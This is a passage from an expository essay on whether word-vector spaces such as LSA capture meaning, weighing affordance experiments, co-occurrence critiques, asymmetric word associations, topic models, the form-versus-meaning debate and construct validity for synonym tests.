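The ratings are ranges because half the students first rated how easily they could imagine each event. The cosines don't distinguish leaves from water, but the students did so easily. None of the correlations between cosines and ratings within each version was significant either.

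The whole-sentence comparison is not very informative, because the versions differ by only a word or two, so their average vectors have to be similar. Comparing the key words is a fairer test, and in that test LSA does pick out the familiar version. But Glenberg and Robertson chose the sentences to make the cosines match, so the experiment shows that such failures exist, not how common they are.

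A second experiment controlled for the possibility that the unworkable objects were just odder by using each object in both sensible and silly situations. For example, it is sensible for Kate to reach up with a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, but silly for her to get down on her hands and knees to scrape beer off it. For a floor tile, the sensible and silly actions swap. In all three experiments, people easily told the sensible situations from the nonsense.

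Glenberg and Robertson explain this with affordances, the actions an object makes possible for a particular body. They propose that people understand a sentence by connecting its phrases to objects or to perceptual memories of them, working out the affordances, and checking whether these fit together. They cite correlations of .90 to .96 between how sensible an event seemed to students and how easily the students could imagine it. These correlations are weaker support than they look because the same students answered both questions, and the questions are nearly the same.

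Burgess (2000), in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*, replies that it was unfair to compare LSA with students on judging sentences, because the model lacked the students' lifetime of relevant experience. He also argues that LSA models how knowledge is represented, whereas judging a sentence also requires a process that uses that knowledge.

The point about experience has held up fairly well. Language models that learned mostly from text can now generate explanations of why a sweater full of water makes a bad pillow, so text evidently contains a lot of the necessary information. But these models have a great deal of machinery that LSA lacks, so their success doesn't show that LSA's cosines contain that information. The point about process is sound, but it applies to successes as well as failures. If a space needs a separate process to make a judgement, neither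 can be attributed to the space alone. The TOEFL score therefore measures the vectors together with the rule of picking the highest cosine, and that rule suits synonym questions particularly well.

### Lawyers, sharks and kangaroos

The psychologist Robert French argued in 1990 that some questions would always expose a computer that had not lived as people do. One example was how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a glamorous film star. Turney replied that the web-count method from the synonym tests could answer such questions too. French and Labiouse (2001) tried the method on them in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*.

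French and Labiouse asked 26 undergraduates to rate lawyers as sharks, kangaroos, telephones and so on. The students rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. A program using web counts rated them as most like computers, cats and telephones, and "slimeballs" came last with 1.06 out of 10, just below "kangaroos" at 1.17. French and Labiouse then had the program rate 20 first names, half men's and half women's, as names for a father and as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at .99, and "John" was rated the best name for either parent.

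They also explain why the same counts work for synonyms. Writers avoid repeating words, so an article about a blunder will soon call it a mistake or a slip, which puts synonyms near one another. Writers have no similar habit of putting "banana split" near "medicine", but people can still make sense of a banana split as medicine, perhaps by remembering ice cream after having their tonsils out.

This is good evidence that success on synonyms need not carry over to other judgements. It is weaker evidence about vector spaces, because web counts measure whether words occur near each other, while vector similarity measures whether they occur in similar contexts. The counts fail for names because "father" and "mother" often appear together. Comparing contexts might work better, since "John" and "father" both tend to occur with "he".

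In a second paper, from 2002, French and Labiouse list four problems for programs that rely on co-occurrence. The space is fixed, while people's sense of similarity changes with the situation. The programs can't detect abstract patterns, especially ones spread over distant parts of a text. They have no knowledge of the world from experience or teaching. They also treat words as indivisible, so they would miss the "ugly" in "Flugly". Modern language models have made progress on at least two of these problems, because their vectors change with the sentence and they can split an unfamiliar word into pieces.

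Bullinaria and Levy agree that co-occurrence is unlikely to capture every aspect of meaning. They reserve judgement on the sharks and the names until someone trains a model on text from which it could learn them. They claim that co-occurrence captures a surprising amount of meaning and provides a solid foundation for fuller representations. The high scores support this claim, but it is weaker than the claim that a high-scoring space has captured meaning as a whole.

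French and Labiouse add that an examiner could always drop the questions a program answers well and keep the rest. This would rig a comparison between programs and people, but it is a sensible way to find the limits of a space. Synonym scores alone show only how a space performs on the kind of question that co-occurrence handles best.

### Close, but related how?

In LSA, antonyms were as close on average as synonyms, with a cosine of about .18. Singular and plural forms were slightly closer, and compound words were about that close to their parts. Two words with a cosine at that level could therefore be synonyms, antonyms, or the singular and plural of the same word.

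Landauer and colleagues say that LSA infers only relations of similarity. In their example of indirect inference, someone who reads that John is Bob's father and Mary is Ann's mother, and then that Mary is Bob's mother, suspects that Bob and Ann are brother and sister. A word-vector space could move "Bob" and "Ann" closer together after the same sentences, but the distance between them would not show whether Bob is Ann's brother or her husband.

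Ordinary synonym tests reveal little about whether a space can tell synonyms from antonyms, because the wrong alternatives are seldom opposites. Suppose a tester replaced one wrong alternative in every item with an antonym of the stem. If synonyms and antonyms were equally close to their stems on average, with the same spread, and the other two alternatives were never the closest, the space would score about 50%, while people's scores would barely change.

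One defence of vectors that place opposites close together is that opposites really are similar. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, appear in the same sentences, and differ in one respect. This is reasonable, but it means closeness can't measure sameness of meaning. Another defence is that the direction between two vectors, rather than the distance, might represent the relation. The evidence for this is poor for dictionary relations, which matter most here, because their directions were barely more consistent than those for shuffled pairs. A researcher can also train a classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms using the vectors, but if it succeeds, people's labels will have supplied part of the answer.

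### Can distances match human associations?

Distance is the same in both directions, but human judgements of similarity often aren't, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977. People typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance from x to z can't be longer than the distance from x to z through y. Similarity judgements can break this rule. A gas flame is like the moon because both give light, and the moon is like a ball because both are round, but a gas flame is nothing like a ball.

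In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) found the same patterns in word associations. Of 45,063 associated pairs, 86% were at least ten times as likely in one direction as in the other. People say "beer" when given "keg" but seldom say "keg" when given "beer". "Asteroid" leads to "belt", and "belt" to "buckle", but "asteroid" hardly ever leads to "buckle".

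The cosine is symmetric, and the angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. For three words this gives a lower limit:

cos(1, 3) ≥ cos(1, 2) cos(2, 3) − sin(1, 2) sin(2, 3).

If the first two cosines are both .9, the third must be at least .81 − .19, or .62. If they are both .7, the minimum is about zero. If they are both .18, the average for synonyms in LSA, it is −.94, which rules out almost nothing. The inequality therefore rarely requires two unrelated words to be close together. Griffiths and colleagues find that the inequality is usually satisfied because the words in such a chain are further apart in the space than people's associations would suggest.

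Their alternative is a topic model, which represents a topic as a list of probabilities for words. The association from word 1 to word 2 is a conditional probability:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ_z P(w₂ | z) P(z | w₁),

where z runs over the topics. Take two equally common topics with invented probabilities. "Asteroid" has a probability of .02 in astronomy and 0 in clothing, "buckle" has 0 and .02, and "belt" has .03 in both. "Asteroid" then leads to "belt" with probability .03, while "belt" leads to "asteroid" with only .5 × .02, or .01. "Belt" leads to "buckle" with .01 too, but "asteroid" never leads to "buckle".

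The inner product Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ, the cosine before dividing by the vectors' lengths, does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, but it is still symmetric. The table compares the measures on 4,471 cue words. The last column shows where people's most common response ranked among the other 4,470 words.

| Measure | Same in both directions? | Bound by the triangle inequality? | Median rank of top response |
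|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, cosine | yes | yes | 31 |
| LSA, inner product | yes | no | 28 |
| Topic model, conditional probability | no | no | 18 |
| Raw counts, conditional probability | no | no | 50.5 |

Raw counts aren't bound by either geometric constraint, yet they predict worst, so avoiding the constraints isn't enough for good predictions. Much of the asymmetry may also have little to do with meaning. Guessing that people move from the rarer word to the more common one gave the right direction for 79% of the asymmetric pairs, and the topic model did no better.

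Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, answer that free association involves a choice among competing words, so a model needs a rule for choosing. They used

P(target | cue) = cos(cue, target) / Σ_w cos(cue, w),

where the sum covers the cue's closest neighbours. In one space "baby" is the 22nd closest word to "stork", while "stork" is only the 9,279th closest to "baby". The cosine between them is the same either way, but "baby" has far more competition around it, so the probabilities differ. With this rule, two of the three models they tested predicted the direction of associations about as well as the topic model did. LSA still did no better than chance.

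Jones and colleagues also doubt that associations can test the triangle inequality. The inequality allows "asteroid" and "buckle" to be fairly far apart, and two words can have something in common even if nobody gives one as a response to the other. When they kept only triples in which people had produced all three associations, the third association tended to be stronger when the first two were (r = .42). But this selection removes cases like "asteroid" and "buckle", which were the evidence for violations.

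A solution that works in principle may not work in practice. In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) turned word2vec and GloVe vectors into conditional probabilities with a similar rule. When the first two links in a triple of words were strong, the third was never close to zero, whereas it often is for people. A topic model and plain co-occurrence frequencies both reproduced the human pattern, although the topic model was worse at predicting associations overall.

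Most of this does little to weaken the claim that a space ranks word pairs by similarity. Datasets such as SimLex-999 have one rating per pair, so a measure's symmetry is no disadvantage on them. The geometry matters when someone claims that people's knowledge of words is organised like the space. That claim has to include a rule for predicting people's responses from distances, and the rule also needs testing.

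### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a broader argument about any system that learns only from text. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no data from which to learn that relation.

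"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

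An octopus that good at predicting messages would presumably do well on a synonym test. So on this definition, even a perfect score is not evidence that a space captures meaning, and improving the test would not help. Critics have mostly disputed either the definition or the claim that form contains too little to learn meaning from.

Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, and that a model could acquire this role without any link to objects. On that view, distances between word vectors are relevant to meaning, but a single number for each pair of words describes very little of a concept's role.

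*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much meaning can be learned from form alone. It considers text that includes assertions, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can work out from enough assertions which expressions are equivalent, without running the program. If values depend on context, this can be impossible. The result partly supports both sides, because text does contain such clues, but the meaning of ordinary words often depends on context.

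There is also direct evidence that text preserves some of the structure of perception. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colour words in language models with the distances between colours as people see them, and found a significant match. Such a match doesn't show that a model can tell which colour each word refers to. If every colour word moved around the colour wheel by the same amount, the distances between them would stay the same, but every word would name the wrong colour.

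Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) suggest that distributional models capture a statistical scaffolding that helps people acquire language and communicate. In their view, human cognition has shaped this scaffolding through cultural evolution. If so, a model's human-like results could come from the text it was trained on, which makes them less surprising and weaker evidence that the model works like a person.

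### Convergent and discriminating evidence

Bender and Koller and their critics can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a space captures meaning, because they define meaning differently. Psychologists face a similar problem with properties such as intelligence or anxiety. They ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed assessing construct validity by checking whether different methods of measuring the same property agree (convergent evidence) and whether measures of different properties agree less, even when they use the same method (discriminant evidence).

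Suppose a researcher scores 50 word-vector spaces on three tests. Across the spaces, scores on a test of semantic categories correlate .50 with scores on a synonym test and .85 with scores on a test that sorts words into parts of speech. The category test is supposed to measure meaning, like the synonym test, and shares only a method with the part-of-speech test, since both compare words with the centres of groups. The category test would then look more like a measure of how neatly words cluster than a measure of meaning.

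This worry applies to real vectors, since the PPMI vectors that did best on Bullinaria and Levy's semantic tests also did well on parts of speech. Bullinaria and Levy describe a 1992 study by Finch and Chater that counted how often 1,000 common words occurred near the 150 most frequent words in newsgroup messages. The resulting clusters closely matched linguists' hierarchy of syntactic categories, and some also grouped words related in meaning. A similar set of frequent, mostly grammatical words was enough to roughly match LSA on TOEFL, so much the same kind of information can produce both good syntactic categories and a respectable score on a vocabulary test.

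A synonym score probably doesn't measure mainly grammar. The alternatives in an item are often the same part of speech, as in the one with four adverbs, so the answer can't be found from grammatical category alone. LSA also scores far above chance on the TOEFL, even though it separates parts of speech poorly and does badly on grammatical analogies. If synonym scores depended mainly on grammar, LSA's should have been low.

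A tester can also guard against other explanations for a good score by matching the answer choices for word frequency, including word pairs that are associated but not similar, and adding opposites. Each change removes a way to score well without capturing meaning, so doing well on the modified test is stronger evidence that a space captures meaning than a higher score on an ordinary test.

Agreement between tests is most useful as evidence when the tests have little in common. Two sets of similarity ratings may agree because both depend on how people interpret a rating scale. Agreement between ratings and reaction times is more convincing, since people can't easily make themselves recognise a word faster to suit a theory. But both tests still use the cosine, so a flaw in how the space represents frequent words could affect both.

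The table lists claims people base on a good score, roughly from weakest to strongest. For each claim, the last column gives a result that should make a reader doubt it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The space ranks synonyms above unrelated words | A score above chance and above simple baselines on unseen items | Picking the most frequent alternative scores as well |
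| Word use in text contains much of what a vocabulary test requires | The same, from a space built only from text that doesn't include the answers | The score depends on a hand-made dictionary or on leaked items |
| Closeness follows similarity of meaning | Ratings of similarity that include associated pairs and opposites, with controls for frequency and grammar | Synonyms and antonyms are equally close |
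| The space represents how words are related | Directions or other features that identify the relation in new pairs | Shuffled pairs do as well as true ones |
| The space models people's knowledge of words | Matching errors, associations and reaction times, with a stated rule for turning distances into responses | People's responses differ by direction and the model's don't |
| People learn meanings by a similar process | Signs that learners use the same statistics, a simulation with a realistic amount of text, and successful new predictions | Learning that depends on what a child sees or does, and not on the statistics |
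| The space captures what words refer to | A link from words to objects, pictures or actions that picks out the right ones | Swapping the referents would leave every distance unchanged |
| The system understands the words | A definition of understanding, then success in new situations, in reasoning and in action, including on questions chosen to expose its weaknesses | It can't tell leaves from water as a filling for a pillow |
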